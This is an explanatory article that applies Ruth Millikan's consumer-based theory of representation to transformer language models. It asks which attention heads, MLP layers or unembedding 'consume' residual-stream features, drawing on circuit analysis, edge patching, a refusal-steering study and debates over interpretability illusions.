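# Identifying the downstream consumers of residual-stream features in transformers

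## Producers, consumers and the residual stream

In the philosophy of mind, the consumer of a representation is the system that uses it. Consumer-based theories hold that an inner state, such as a firing pattern in a frog's brain, represents something partly because another system has the function of responding to that state. Ruth Millikan developed the best-known theory of this kind, beginning with her 1984 book *Language, Thought and Other Biological Categories*.

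Researchers routinely describe the inner states of transformers, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as representing things too. For example, they have found a direction in a model's internal activity that steers it towards or away from refusing a request. If Millikan's approach applies to such a state, something in the network must consume it. Many components could do so, because a transformer's components read from and write to shared vectors, and whatever one component adds is available to many later ones.

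### The residual stream

A transformer language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each token, scores every possible next token. It keeps one vector, a list of numbers, for each token position. The vectors have 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model still used in research, and tens of thousands in the largest models. An embedding table supplies the starting vector. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part (a multi-layer perceptron, the classic form of neural network), and each part computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it.

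After the last layer, the vector at a position is therefore a sum:

h_final = embedding + all attention outputs + all MLP outputs

The equation is exact, but its terms depend on one another. Each component computes its output from the stream as it stood when that component ran, so a change to an early term also changes later ones. A component is said to "read" the stream when it multiplies the stream by a matrix of learned weights, and to "write" to it when it adds a vector. What a component has written stays in the sum unless another component cancels it by adding the negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this, such as MLP neurons that write roughly the opposite of the direction they read.

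The individual numbers in the vector have no special meaning, because rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the space along which the model's state varies with some property of the text. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count something as a feature only if its activation predicts the presence of a concept and changing it affects behaviour associated with that concept. They don't require a feature to be a line, since some may be curved surfaces. They also warn that a direction that steers refusal may be only one of several structures through which a model encodes refusal.

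Suppose the residual stream at some position is x = x₀ + a·v, where v is a direction and a is the amount of it present. A component with reading matrix R receives Rx = Rx₀ + a·Rv. If Rv is zero, the direction makes no difference to that component, and the larger Rv is, the more difference it makes. This leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each component reads it. For a fixed input, this roughly multiplies the stream by a constant, but a change in a can change the constant and so slightly affect even components for which Rv is zero.

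An MLP layer reads only the residual-stream vector h at its own position and computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where b₁ and b₂ are constants. The matrix W₁ takes many weighted sums of h, the function σ applies something like a threshold to each sum, and W₂ turns the results into a vector to add to the stream. Each row of W₁ belongs to one neuron, so *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) treats every neuron as reading one direction and writing another.

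Attention heads, which run in parallel within each attention layer, carry information between positions. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes a head as reading the streams at the current position and all earlier ones, then writing to the current one. Its computation separates into two circuits. The QK circuit determines where the head attends. The head computes a query, W_Q x_i, from the stream at the current position i, and a key, W_K x_j, from the stream at each available position j. It takes the dot product of the query with each key and converts these scores into weights that sum to one. The OV circuit determines what the head carries over. The matrix W_V extracts a value from each position, the head sums the values using these weights, and W_O maps the sum back into the stream. In the small models that Elhage and colleagues studied, for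 example, the QK circuit of some heads made the fragment "R" attend to an earlier " Ralph", and the OV circuit raised the score of the missing letters, "alph".

A direction v can enter a head through the query, where it affects which positions the head attends to, through the key, where it affects how much attention this position receives, or through the value, where it affects what the head copies from this position. Through the OV circuit, an amount a of v at position j arrives at position i as a·A_ij·W_O W_V v, where A_ij is the attention weight. This vector usually points in a different direction from v. Through the key, the same amount of v shifts an attention score by a quantity that depends on the query at i, so the effect can be large at one later token and tiny at the next. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) points out that attention patterns are also easier to inspect than value vectors,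 because anyone can plot a pattern and read it, while a value vector is dense and its coordinates have no reason to match anything a human can name.

Each attention head can read from and write to only a small subspace of the residual stream, because its internal vectors are short, often with only 64 or 128 numbers. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compared the heads within one layer and found that they have a weak tendency to read from distinct subspaces and to write to slightly less distinct ones.

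The unembedding is the last component to read from the residual stream. It holds a vector u_t for every token t in the vocabulary, and the token's score, or logit, is the dot product of h_final with u_t. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) gives this formula for a model with a single layer. Because the stream is a sum, a direction can reach the unembedding without passing through any component in between. In a model with no layers, the embedding feeds straight into the unembedding, so the model can at best learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

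Later layers at the same position can read what a component writes there, as can the final unembedding at that position. Heads in later layers can also read it from later positions through their keys and values, whether those positions are one token away or hundreds. Nothing at an earlier position can read it. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) notes that heads can recover information many layers after some component wrote it at another token.

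Wang counted the pairs in which one component writes to the residual stream and another could read what it wrote, finding about 630 million in GPT-2 small and 130 billion in Pythia-6.9B. Almost no two directions in the residual stream are exactly perpendicular. If the stream has d dimensions, two random directions have an average squared cosine of 1/d, or about 0.0013 for GPT-2 small. On a strict count, then, nearly every later component reads nearly every direction a little.

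Wang scored pairs of heads in trained models by how well the writing head's strongest directions line up with the reading head's, and between 70 and 89 per cent of pairs scored far from chance. Some pairs were strongly aligned, and others were less aligned than expected by chance. The scores are computed from the weights alone, so they show which channels a model has but not how much passes through them on a given text.

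### Millikan's theory of representation

Teleological theories of content, or teleosemantics, explain what a state represents by appeal to functions, in the sense in which the function of the heart is to pump blood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* separates the question of what makes a state a representation from the question of what gives it its particular content. These theories appeal to functions because representations can be wrong. If a thought were about whatever causes it, a small fox that made someone think "cat" would be part of what the thought is about, and the thought could not be mistaken. Functions allow for error because a thing can have a function and fail to perform it.

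On Millikan's version, every representation is fundamentally a message that a producer makes and one or more consumers respond to. Natural selection or individual learning must have fitted the producer and consumers to cooperate. Her standard example is a beaver in danger, which slaps its tail on the water, and nearby beavers dive for cover. The slapping beaver is the producer, the splash is the representation and the diving beavers are the consumers. Subsystems fill these roles inside a single animal. When a small, dark, moving object crosses a frog's field of view, the frog's visual system produces a signal, and the motor machinery that shoots out the tongue consumes it.

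The theory rests on proper functions. An item's proper function is, roughly, the effect that explains why selection favoured or kept things of its kind. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) gives two ways for an item to have one. The item may be a copy of earlier items that performed the function, and exist because they performed it. Or it may be the product of a device that has its own function and normally carries it out by making items of this sort. *Millikan and Her Critics* (Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford, 2013) illustrates the second kind, called a derived function, with a chameleon. The function of the chameleon's pigment mechanism is to match the skin to the background, and each skin pattern inherits the function of hiding the animal, even if no chameleon has ever displayed that exact pattern. Any application to language models would rely on derived functions, since a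 model constantly enters states it never entered in training.

An item's history determines its proper function, regardless of what the item can do now. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has pumping as its function. Millikan also imagines a molecule-for-molecule double of a person that forms by cosmic accident. The double's heart would beat as well as the original's, but it would have no proper function because it has the wrong history. She contrasts her notion with that of the philosopher Robert Cummins, for whom a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of a larger system. Under Cummins's definition, clouds have the function of producing rain in the water cycle, even though they have no proper function in Millikan's sense.

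A Normal condition (the capital N marks a technical term) is one we must cite to explain how a thing performed its function on the occasions that led to its being kept. For a heart, the Normal conditions include a supply of blood and a connection to the right vessels.

Content follows from these two definitions. Diving helped beavers survive when there was danger nearby and wasted energy when there was none. Danger at the time and place of the splash is therefore a Normal condition for the consumers' success, and on Millikan's theory the splash represents that danger. Fleeing beavers also need oxygen, but the splash does not represent it. Ryder and colleagues explain that a representation belongs to a family whose members map onto states of the world by a rule. Splashes at other times and places map onto danger at those times and places, while the oxygen stays the same. Honeybee dances follow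 a richer rule, which maps the length and direction of the dancer's run to the distance and direction of nectar.

The content of the frog's signal differs from what triggers it because the content depends on the consumer's needs. Any small, dark, moving object triggers the signal, but tongue-darting spread among frogs because it fed them, which it did only when the object was edible. On Millikan's account, the signal means that there is frog food here now, and a frog that snaps at a drifting speck of dirt has made an error. If the same signal were connected to a consumer with different needs, the same reasoning could yield a different content.

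The philosopher Marc Artiga has condensed the theory into a definition. According to Artiga, in *Signaling without Cooperation*, R represents a state of affairs S if and only if there are two systems, a producer P and a consumer C, that satisfy these clauses:

- (1a) P has the function of producing R when S obtains.
- (1b) C has the function of bringing about some effect E, and S figures in the Normal explanation of how C does so.
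- (2) P and C have evolved together, so that the presence and proper working of each is a Normal condition for the other's performing its function.

His example is the white-browed scrubwren, a small bird that trills when a predator approaches. Clause 1a requires that some mechanism in the caller have the function of producing the trill in the presence of a predator, so a noise that merely happened to accompany predators would not qualify. Clause 1b requires that the listeners' response have the function of getting them to safety. Nobody can explain how that response has worked in the past without mentioning approaching predators, so the trill represents an approaching predator.

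Clause 2 is the co-adaptation condition. Artiga defends it by arguing that callers would stop calling if they gained nothing from the listeners' response, and listeners would come to ignore the calls if they gained nothing from them. Caller and listener need only partly share an interest, and not every call has to reach a listener, provided that enough calls of that type do. Suppose a hawk learned to find scrubwrens by their trills. Its behaviour would depend on the call, and homing in on the call might even become one of its functions. But the hawk's success would not help explain why scrubwrens call, so under clause 2 the hawk is only an eavesdropper.

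Some philosophers reject the clause. Kim Sterelny and Ulrich Stegmann point to predatory fireflies whose females imitate the mating flashes of another species and eat the males that respond. The flash seems to mean "female ready to mate", although predator and prey share no interests. Artiga thinks the standard theory can account for such cases. He also notes that someone who gave up cooperation could keep clause 1b and build a theory on the consumer alone. The counterexamples all involve signals between animals, so it's unclear how much they bear on representations inside a single system.

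### How much the consumer settles

Many readers think Millikan already holds that the consumer alone determines content. David Papineau, another founder of teleosemantics, analyses the alarm calls of vervet monkeys this way in *Teleosemantics*. The monkeys run into trees at the leopard call, look up at the eagle call and look down at the snake call. On his analysis, each call is true when circumstances make the listeners' response appropriate.

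Millikan rejects the consumer-only reading, according to a personal communication and an unpublished manuscript cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. But the entry acknowledges that many passages in her early work suggest this reading, and Ryder and colleagues report that she considers the consumers' functions the most important factor in fixing content.

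On Millikan's account, the producer's abilities limit how specific a signal's content can be. She considers the objection that an infected fly does a frog no good, so her theory may imply that the frog's signal means "food that is not infected". She replies that the signal could mean this only if the visual system had the function of producing states that map onto uninfected food, which would require sensitivity to signs of infection that the system lacks. If she is right, working out what a direction in a transformer represents requires knowing not only its consumer but also which components write it and what they can detect.

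Even so, critics worry that Millikan's theory gives the consumer too large a role in determining what a state represents. Paul Pietroski imagined the kimu, colour-blind creatures in which a mutation produces an inner state in response to red. Kimu enjoy the state, so each morning they climb the nearest hill to see the red sunrise, which keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because it helps kimu avoid the snorf. On Millikan's theory the state means something like "fewer snorf this way", though a kimu might not recognise a snorf in front of it. Pietroski thinks the state obviously means red. Millikan accepts the result and argues that a state need not represent the properties that cause it. Similarly, the text that activates a direction in a transformer could differ from what later components use that direction to represent.

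### Readers and consumers

It is easy to see who sends and who receives a signal among beavers or scrubwrens, but harder inside a brain. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has discussed research on rat navigation in which the evidence suggests an internal map but no separate mechanism that reads it. Millikan accepts that there need be no inner reader and that producers and consumers can share components. Others, including Rosa Cao, doubt that the sender-receiver model suits complex information-processing systems at all.

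A transformer's wiring is completely known, but that isn't enough to identify which components consume a given feature. Once a component writes to the residual stream, every later component at that position receives the vector, as does every later attention head operating at a subsequent position. Many of these components also write results that still later components read, so the same MLP layer may respond to one direction and help produce another.

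It therefore helps to distinguish readers from consumers. A reader is any component whose output causally depends on a direction, whether or not that direction represents anything. Researchers can identify readers in the finished model by changing the activation along the direction and seeing which components' outputs change. A consumer, in Millikan's sense, is a system that performs its proper function by responding to a representation. Proper function depends on history, which for a transformer means training. Millikan's accidental double illustrates the difference. If a random number generator happened to produce exactly the weights of a trained model, the resulting network would have the same readers but, on her account, no consumers.

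A reader of a direction also doesn't automatically become its consumer just because training produced the network. The reader's response may be a side effect of weights that training shaped for something else, or its relation to the writer of the direction may be like the hawk's to the scrubwren. This leaves open whether training by backpropagation, the procedure that computes how each weight should change to reduce the model's error, can satisfy the co-adaptation condition.

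There are four main answers to what the consumer of a direction is:

- Each attention head or MLP layer that reads the direction is a consumer of it, so that one direction may have many.
- The unembedding is the consumer, because it turns the final state of the stream into the scores that make up the model's output.
- The whole network downstream of the point where the direction appears is a single consumer.
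- No particular consumer has to be found, because a direction can qualify as a representation on other grounds.

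## The view that each head or MLP layer that reads a direction is a consumer

Millikan's consumers inside an animal are subsystems with their own jobs, such as the machinery that shoots out a frog's tongue. The closest counterparts in a transformer are its attention heads and MLP layers, so the simplest view is that every head or MLP layer that reads a direction consumes it.

Attention heads and MLP layers also specialise. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) notes that models tend to rely on attention heads for tasks that involve manipulating text from the prompt, while researchers have mostly linked MLP layers to recalling facts and common word pairs. A consumer must have a function, and a specialised component is more likely to have one than an arbitrary slice of the network.

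Their main example is a task in which GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "After Mary and John arrived, John handed a book to", where the right answer is the name that appears only once. Kevin Wang and colleagues had already traced how the model finds it. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal at the last position, and this signal mostly indicates whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening pair. Heads in layers 9 to 11, called name movers, read the signal through their queries, attend to the other name and copy it to the last position.

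Millikan's theory fits this case well. Suppose training gave the name movers the function of copying the right name. The signal helps them do this only if it matches the actual order of the names, so the signal represents that order. If the signal is wrong, the heads copy the wrong name, and the theory counts the signal as a misrepresentation.

### Reading strength from the weights

One way to find the components that read a direction is to inspect their weights. Suppose the residual stream at some position is h = (3, 1, 0) and the direction is v = (1, 0, 0). A neuron with input weights (2, 0, 0) reads v, because it receives 2 × 3 = 6, all of it from v. A neuron with input weights (0, 5, 0) receives a similar total, 5 × 1 = 5, but doesn't read v, because none of that total comes from v.

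For a neuron with input weights w, the dot product w·v measures how strongly it reads the direction v. Dividing it by the lengths of w and v gives their cosine similarity, which makes neurons with large and small weights comparable. Neither number shows whether the neuron's output will change. If a neuron outputs zero until its input reaches 8, an input of 6 from v alone has no effect.

For an attention head, we have to test the queries, keys and values separately by computing W_Q v, W_K v and W_V v. Even a large W_Q v may not change where the head attends. It changes the score of each position j by an amount proportional to (W_Q v)·k_j, where k_j is the key at j. If all the scores change by the same amount, the attention weights stay the same.

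In GPT-2 small, each of a head's query, key and value matrices maps the stream's 768 dimensions to 64, so at least 704 dimensions have no effect on its output. An MLP layer has 3,072 neurons, and usually some of them read any given direction. The claim that "the layer 9 MLP reads v" is therefore much weaker than the claim that a particular head's queries read it.

The same approach works for pairs of components. If an earlier layer writes through the matrix W_out and a later one reads through W_in, the product W_in W_out describes how much of the earlier layer's output the later one reads. Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights, because they act like direct connections between layers that may be far apart. If the product is zero, the later layer cannot directly read anything the earlier one writes.

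For two attention heads, there are three such connections. In Q-composition, the later head's queries read what the earlier head wrote, in K-composition its keys do, and in V-composition its values do. Write W_OV for the product W_O W_V and W_QK for the product of the transposed W_Q with W_K. Elhage and colleagues then score the K-composition between an earlier head 1 and a later head 2 as

‖W_QK² W_OV¹‖ / (‖W_QK²‖ ‖W_OV¹‖)

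where the superscripts identify the heads and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score for Q-composition uses the transpose of W_QK², and the score for V-composition uses W_OV² instead. Random matrices also overlap a little, so Elhage and colleagues subtract the average score for random matrices of the same shapes.

They used these scores to study a two-layer model without MLP layers. One first-layer head attends mainly to the previous token and writes information about it at the current position. Some second-layer heads, which they call induction heads, read that information through their keys. If a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry", an induction head at the second "Harry" attends to "Potter" because the token before it was also "Harry", and raises the probability that "Potter" comes next. The information about the previous token is useful to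 the head only if it is correct, so an induction head is another plausible consumer.

The list of readers depends on exactly how reading is measured. Elhage and colleagues later found a bug that had made their code compute a different quantity. The corrected scores still linked the previous-token head to the induction heads, but they also showed that two induction heads read from a second head, which attends to the last several tokens.

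### Finding readers by intervention

Researchers test what a component reads on a given text by changing its input and observing the result. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* describes a simple test of this kind on a tiny model with two layers and one head in each, trained on a symbolic version of the name task. Subtracting the first layer's output from the second head's query input cut accuracy by about 100 per cent, compared with 93 per cent for the value input and 27 per cent for the key input. The second head therefore reads the first layer's output through all three inputs, but the query and value inputs matter much more than the key input.

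Edge patching extends this test to large models. An edge is a connection from one writer, u, to one input of one reader, r. Researchers run the model under two conditions and record the activations, then repeat the second run while giving r the version of u from the first. All other readers of u continue to receive the version from the second run. The indirect effect of the edge is

IE(u → r) = m(second run with the edge replaced) − m(second run)

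where m measures the output, usually as the difference between the logits of two possible next tokens. If m is −2 in the second run and rises to 1 after the replacement, the edge has an indirect effect of 3. This includes everything that later components do in response to the change in r.

A model can have hundreds of thousands of edges, and testing each one separately would take too long. Edge attribution estimates all the effects together from gradients:

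IE(u → r) ≈ (u₁ − u₂) · ∂m/∂r

Here u₁ and u₂ are the writer's outputs in the two runs, and ∂m/∂r is the sensitivity of the final measure to small changes in the reader's input. An edge gets a high score if the writer's output differs between the runs in a direction that affects the measure through the reader's input. Because this sensitivity can change between one run and the other, a refinement called integrated gradients averages it over several intermediate points.

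Gradients can still miss important readers. Elhage and colleagues point out that when an induction head attends almost entirely to one token, a small change to that token's key barely alters the attention weight, so the gradient is close to zero even though the key made the head attend there.

### Where the effect of a refusal vector travels

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) applied edge attribution to steering vectors, which researchers add to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour. They studied a refusal vector, the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. They added or subtracted it at every token position at a single layer in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B, then traced which later components transmitted its effect.

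The two runs that they compared used identical text, one with the steering vector and one without. The measure m was the difference between the logit of the token that the steered model preferred and the logit of the token that the unsteered model preferred. Cheng and colleagues averaged each edge's score over the positions in the response where these tokens differed, using ten intermediate points for the gradients. They then selected a set of high-scoring edges, called a circuit, and ran the steered model with all other edges held at their unsteered values. They called the share of the steering effect that survived the circuit's faithfulness:

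faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(unsteered model)) / (m(steered model) − m(unsteered model))

Recovering 85 per cent of the vector's effect took a circuit of 900 of the 8,790 edges in Gemma (10 per cent), 13,500 of 124,441 in Llama (11 per cent) and 16,100 of 195,865 in Qwen (8 per cent). The edges outside the circuit recovered almost none of it. Many components could read the vector, but most of its effect passed through relatively few edges.

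The table, with figures from Cheng and colleagues, shows what percentage of these edges lead into each kind of input, both in each whole circuit and among its strongest edges (the top 100 for Gemma, 1,000 for Llama and 1,500 for Qwen).

| Input | Gemma circuit | Gemma strongest | Llama circuit | Llama strongest | Qwen circuit | Qwen strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 9.1 | 0.0 | 35.1 | 5.7 | 37.0 | 4.9 |
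| Keys | 0.6 | 0.0 | 8.7 | 1.8 | 6.5 | 0.9 |
| Values | 36.6 | 16.0 | 34.1 | 31.9 | 29.2 | 24.0 |
| MLP layers | 43.6 | 50.0 | 19.7 | 52.8 | 24.2 | 56.0 |
| Unembedding | 10.2 | 34.0 | 2.4 | 7.8 | 3.1 | 14.2 |

Almost all of the strongest edges lead into values, MLP layers and the unembedding. Edges into queries make up more than a third of the whole circuit in Llama and Qwen, but most of them are weak. Their share is large partly because these models have so many queries. In Llama, about 58 per cent of the available edges lead into queries.

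Cheng and colleagues checked this by recording the attention weights without steering and imposing them on the steered model, so that the steering vector could not change where any head attended. This reduced steering performance by only 8.83 per cent on average, with losses of 3 to 15 per cent across models and test sets. Freezing the values instead reduced it by 64 per cent. This test does not rely on gradients, so the weakness of the query and key edges is unlikely to be just an artefact of saturated attention.

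The frozen values included changes that earlier heads and MLP layers had made in response to the vector. To isolate the vector's direct effect, Cheng and colleagues subtracted the vector from the input to each head's values while leaving those other changes in place. This caused a 47 per cent loss, and subtracting the vector from the inputs to the MLP layers caused a 45 per cent loss. Heads and MLP layers thus both read the vector directly, and both readings matter.

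Only 3 to 8 per cent of the edges in the circuits start from the steered vector, and the rest carry what later components wrote in response. Even so, these percentages imply that the circuit includes about 70 of the 188 inputs that could read the vector directly in Gemma, about 380 of 657 in Llama and about 480 of 785 in Qwen, counting a head's queries, keys and values separately. If each of these direct readers is a consumer, the refusal vector has dozens of consumers in Gemma and hundreds in Llama and Qwen.

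These readers respond differently to the same direction. A head's W_OV matrix maps the steering vector to an output vector whose direction doesn't depend on the text. Cheng and colleagues multiplied these output vectors by the unembedding to see which tokens they favoured. In Gemma, the output vector of one layer 16 head favoured words such as "prohibition" and "forbidding". A head in layer 17 worked against the steering, and Cheng and colleagues found the words associated with harm only after reversing the sign of its output.

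The findings of this study may not generalise to all directions. The study covers one concept and one layer in each model, and in the name task the crucial heads read through queries. The steering method also makes it difficult for the vector to act through keys, because adding the same vector at every position shifts every key by roughly the same amount. If the shifts were identical and the model ignored token distance when comparing queries with keys, every attention score at a given query would change equally and the attention weights would stay the same. Layer normalisation and the models' position encodings prevent an exact cancellation, but the added vector still cannot distinguish one token from the others, as a refusal signal that the model itself wrote at only one position could.

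It's also unclear which direction these readers respond to. Cheng and colleagues trained two more steering vectors for each of Gemma and Llama, using different methods. The three vectors for a given model pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.10 and 0.42, yet their circuits overlapped by about 90 per cent or more. A circuit found with one vector also transmitted most of the effect of the others. The vectors may share a part that produces most of their effect. Consistent with this, Cheng and colleagues could set at least 85 per cent of a vector's coordinates to zero with little loss, and the remaining coordinates overlapped between methods more than chance would predict. If the vectors do share such a part, the heads and MLP layers that read the whole vector may be consumers of only that part.

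### Dependence without use

Layer normalisation complicates the view that every reader is a consumer, because changing the amount of one direction can also change the input to components that don't read it. Many current models divide the stream by its root mean square before each layer reads it. For the two neurons in the earlier example, h = (3, 1, 0) gives a divisor of about 1.83, so the first neuron receives 3.29 and the second 2.74. Increasing the amount of v so that h = (4, 1, 0) raises the divisor to 2.38, and the neurons then receive 3.36 and 2.10. The second neuron's input changes more, even though it has no weight on v.

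The effect is so large here because v makes up most of the vector. If v accounted for 5 per cent of the length of a realistic stream, doubling it would change the divisor by only about 0.4 per cent. Makelov and colleagues also report that the divisor varies little between texts in trained models. Still, the dependence is causal, so a strict definition would count every later component as a reader of every direction, although nobody would say that all of them use it.

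Alignment between weights and a direction doesn't establish use either. A head's value weights may align closely with v while the head attends to other positions, or a neuron's threshold may keep it inactive whenever v is present. Makelov and colleagues faced a broader version of this problem when they tried to define the part of the stream that matters for the name task after layer 8. They found no direction that leaves every later head's queries unchanged, so a definition based on all the later heads would have excluded nothing. They instead used the queries of three name movers, which together read 192 of the 768 dimensions, but they could do this only because they already knew which heads mattered.

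Interventions can make a component respond to something it never responds to on ordinary text, even though they seem to avoid the problems above. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that takes a number x, computes the hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third, so the output equals x. The first hidden value varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second would affect the output but is always zero. Only the third seems to carry the signal.

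Now suppose we patch along the direction (1, 1, 0), which combines the first two hidden values. We run the network on 2 and replace the amount of this direction with its amount from a run on 6. The hidden values change from (2, 0, 2) to (4, 2, 2), and the output changes from 2 to 6, just as it would if we had patched the third value. The combined direction appears to carry the input. But it varies with the input only because of the first value, which the output ignores, and it affects the output only through the second value, which is 0 for every input when we don't patch. Makelov and colleagues call the second value dormant, and the patch has activated a dormant pathway.

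Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, inside the layer 8 MLP. This layer sits between the heads that write the name-order signal and the name movers that read it, but it contributed little to the task in the earlier analysis. They used optimisation to find a direction in the layer's hidden activations that would make the model behave as if the names had appeared in the opposite order. Patching along this direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7 per cent. When they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero, the reduction fell to 13.5 per cent. Patching the whole layer slightly increased the preference for the correct name. They found an even more effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, so finding such a direction is not evidence that the layer learned anything about the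 task.

The same method worked much better in the residual stream. Patching along the direction it found there reduced the preference by 140.7 per cent, so on average the model came to prefer the wrong name. With the part of the direction that does not affect the three name movers' queries removed, patching still reduced the preference by 127.5 per cent. The direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction the name movers' attention was most sensitive to, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream because every update at a position passes through it, so no signal from an earlier component can bypass the patch.

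That protection is weaker for claims about a single reader. Most of the stream's dimensions don't affect one head's queries, so the trick from the tiny network can work on that head. A direction could combine one part that varies with the text but doesn't affect the queries and another that affects the queries but rarely varies. Patching along that direction would make the head appear to read a feature it never uses. Researchers can check for this by removing the part that doesn't affect the queries and testing whether the rest still varies with the text and still has an effect.

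A related concern is that steering by adding a vector at every position may activate components that the model's own refusal signal rarely affects. The circuits that Cheng and colleagues found carry the effect of an added vector, and they could include pathways that are inactive on ordinary text.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute that the directions Makelov and colleagues describe are illusions. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, they argue that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. They also attribute the examples in real models to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions.

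The tiny network shows why the definition is open to dispute, because its behaviour fits two descriptions equally well. We can describe its hidden values along the axes (1, 1, 0), (1, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) instead of the original ones. The contributions to the output along these axes are x, −x and x, so the supposedly illusory direction carries the signal and the other two cancel out.

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that their toy example can be redescribed in this way. They argue that a similar redescription of a real model would have to mix the activations of components that do qualitatively different things, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream. They also think it unlikely that every MLP layer between a writer and a reader contains strong signals that happen to cancel. Both their argument and the view that heads and MLP layers are consumers depend on treating these components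 as natural units. Someone who rejects that division has less reason to call the pathway dormant or the individual components consumers.

### When a reader is a consumer

These problems suggest that a consumer must do more than read a direction. The part of the direction that it reads should vary on ordinary text, and its response should affect what the model does on at least some texts. Researchers can test both requirements in a finished model, and the name movers meet them. Millikan would also require that the component's response be part of what explains why training kept its weights as they are. No intervention on the finished model can establish this, because it depends on the model's history.

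The third requirement also means that the size of a component's effect can't determine whether it is a consumer. The 85 per cent threshold that Cheng and colleagues used is a convenient way to define a circuit, but it has no special significance for functions. Suppose a head reads a direction only in legal contracts. Its average effect across all texts would be tiny, yet training might have kept the relevant weights because they help with contracts. Another head might respond strongly to the same direction as a side effect of weights that training kept for a different purpose. On Millikan's theory, only the first head could be a consumer.

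It is also hard to decide how large a consumer should be. An MLP layer contains thousands of neurons that read different directions, so one could argue that each neuron is a consumer. One could equally argue that a group of components is a single consumer. Elhage and colleagues note that two heads linked by V-composition behave much like a single unit, with a combined attention pattern and a combined W_OV matrix. Most of the edges in the refusal circuits run from one later component to another, so the contribution of a component that reads the direction directly often depends on what other components do with its output.

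A defender of the view can reply that biological consumers also depend on other parts of the animal. The machinery that shoots out a frog's tongue helps feed the frog only if the frog swallows and digests the fly, but Millikan still treats that machinery as a consumer of the visual signal. By the same reasoning, a name mover can be a consumer even though its output would be useless without the unembedding.

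## The view that the unembedding is the consumer

A language model's training loss depends only on its output, so name movers and all other components can reduce the loss only through the unembedding. At each position in a training text, the model converts its logits into probabilities, and the loss is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability it gave to y, the token that actually came next. Of the components that read the residual stream, only the unembedding has its output measured directly by this loss. If the unembedding is the consumer, attention heads and MLP layers only prepare its input.

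The mathematics of backpropagation seems to support this view. Setting layer normalisation aside, the loss falls fastest when the final vector h_final moves in the direction

u_y − Σ p_t u_t

where u_t is the unembedding's vector for token t, p_t is that token's predicted probability, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Training pushes h_final towards the vector for the token that came next and away from an average of the vectors for the tokens the model expected. Every earlier weight receives its correction by way of this expression, so training can shape a component only through its effects on what the unembedding receives.

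### Direct logit attribution and the logit lens

The unembedding's response to a direction is easy to calculate. Because h_final is a sum and each logit is a dot product, every term in the sum makes its own contribution to the logit. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) gives the formula, which in the notation used here is

logit_t = u_t·(embedding) + Σ u_t·(attention outputs) + Σ u_t·(MLP outputs)

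If a direction v is present in the final vector in amount a, it contributes a(u_t·v) to the logit of token t, where u_t is the token's unembedding vector. Researchers call this calculation direct logit attribution.

Suppose the stream has three dimensions and the vocabulary has three tokens, with unembedding vectors (3, 1, 0) for "Paris", (1, 1, 0) for "Rome" and (0, −1, 0) for "London". One unit of the direction v = (1, 2, 0) adds 5 to the logit of "Paris", adds 3 to that of "Rome" and subtracts 2 from that of "London". Only differences between logits affect the probabilities. The direction raises the logit of "Paris" by 2 more than that of "Rome", which multiplies the odds of "Paris" against "Rome" by e², or about 7.4. The direction (0, 0, 1) has no direct effect on any logit. Real vocabularies have far more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so few if any directions lack a direct effect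 on the logits.

Layer normalisation complicates the sum, but researchers can measure the divisor on a given text and apply it to every term. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) did this for Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B, and the contributions added up to the models' logit differences with an average error of less than 0.05.

The logit lens applies the unembedding to the whole stream at an intermediate layer, as if the remaining layers did nothing. Suppose the stream in the toy model is (1, 0, 4) halfway through. The logits are 3, 1 and 0, which give "Paris" a probability of about 84 per cent, "Rome" 11 per cent and "London" 4 per cent. The 4 in the third coordinate doesn't affect these probabilities, but a later layer could read it and write something that changes the answer.

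*interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) introduced the method and tried it on GPT-2. The earliest layers often gave nonsense, but later layers gave plausible guesses that gradually approached the final prediction. After "GPT-3, an aut", for example, the guess was "oreceptor" before it settled on "oregressive". *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler et al., 2026) used the prompt "Elon Musk was born in" with a larger, 48-layer version of GPT-2. "Cape" appeared among the top ten tokens at layer 39, and "South" ranked first at layer 42.

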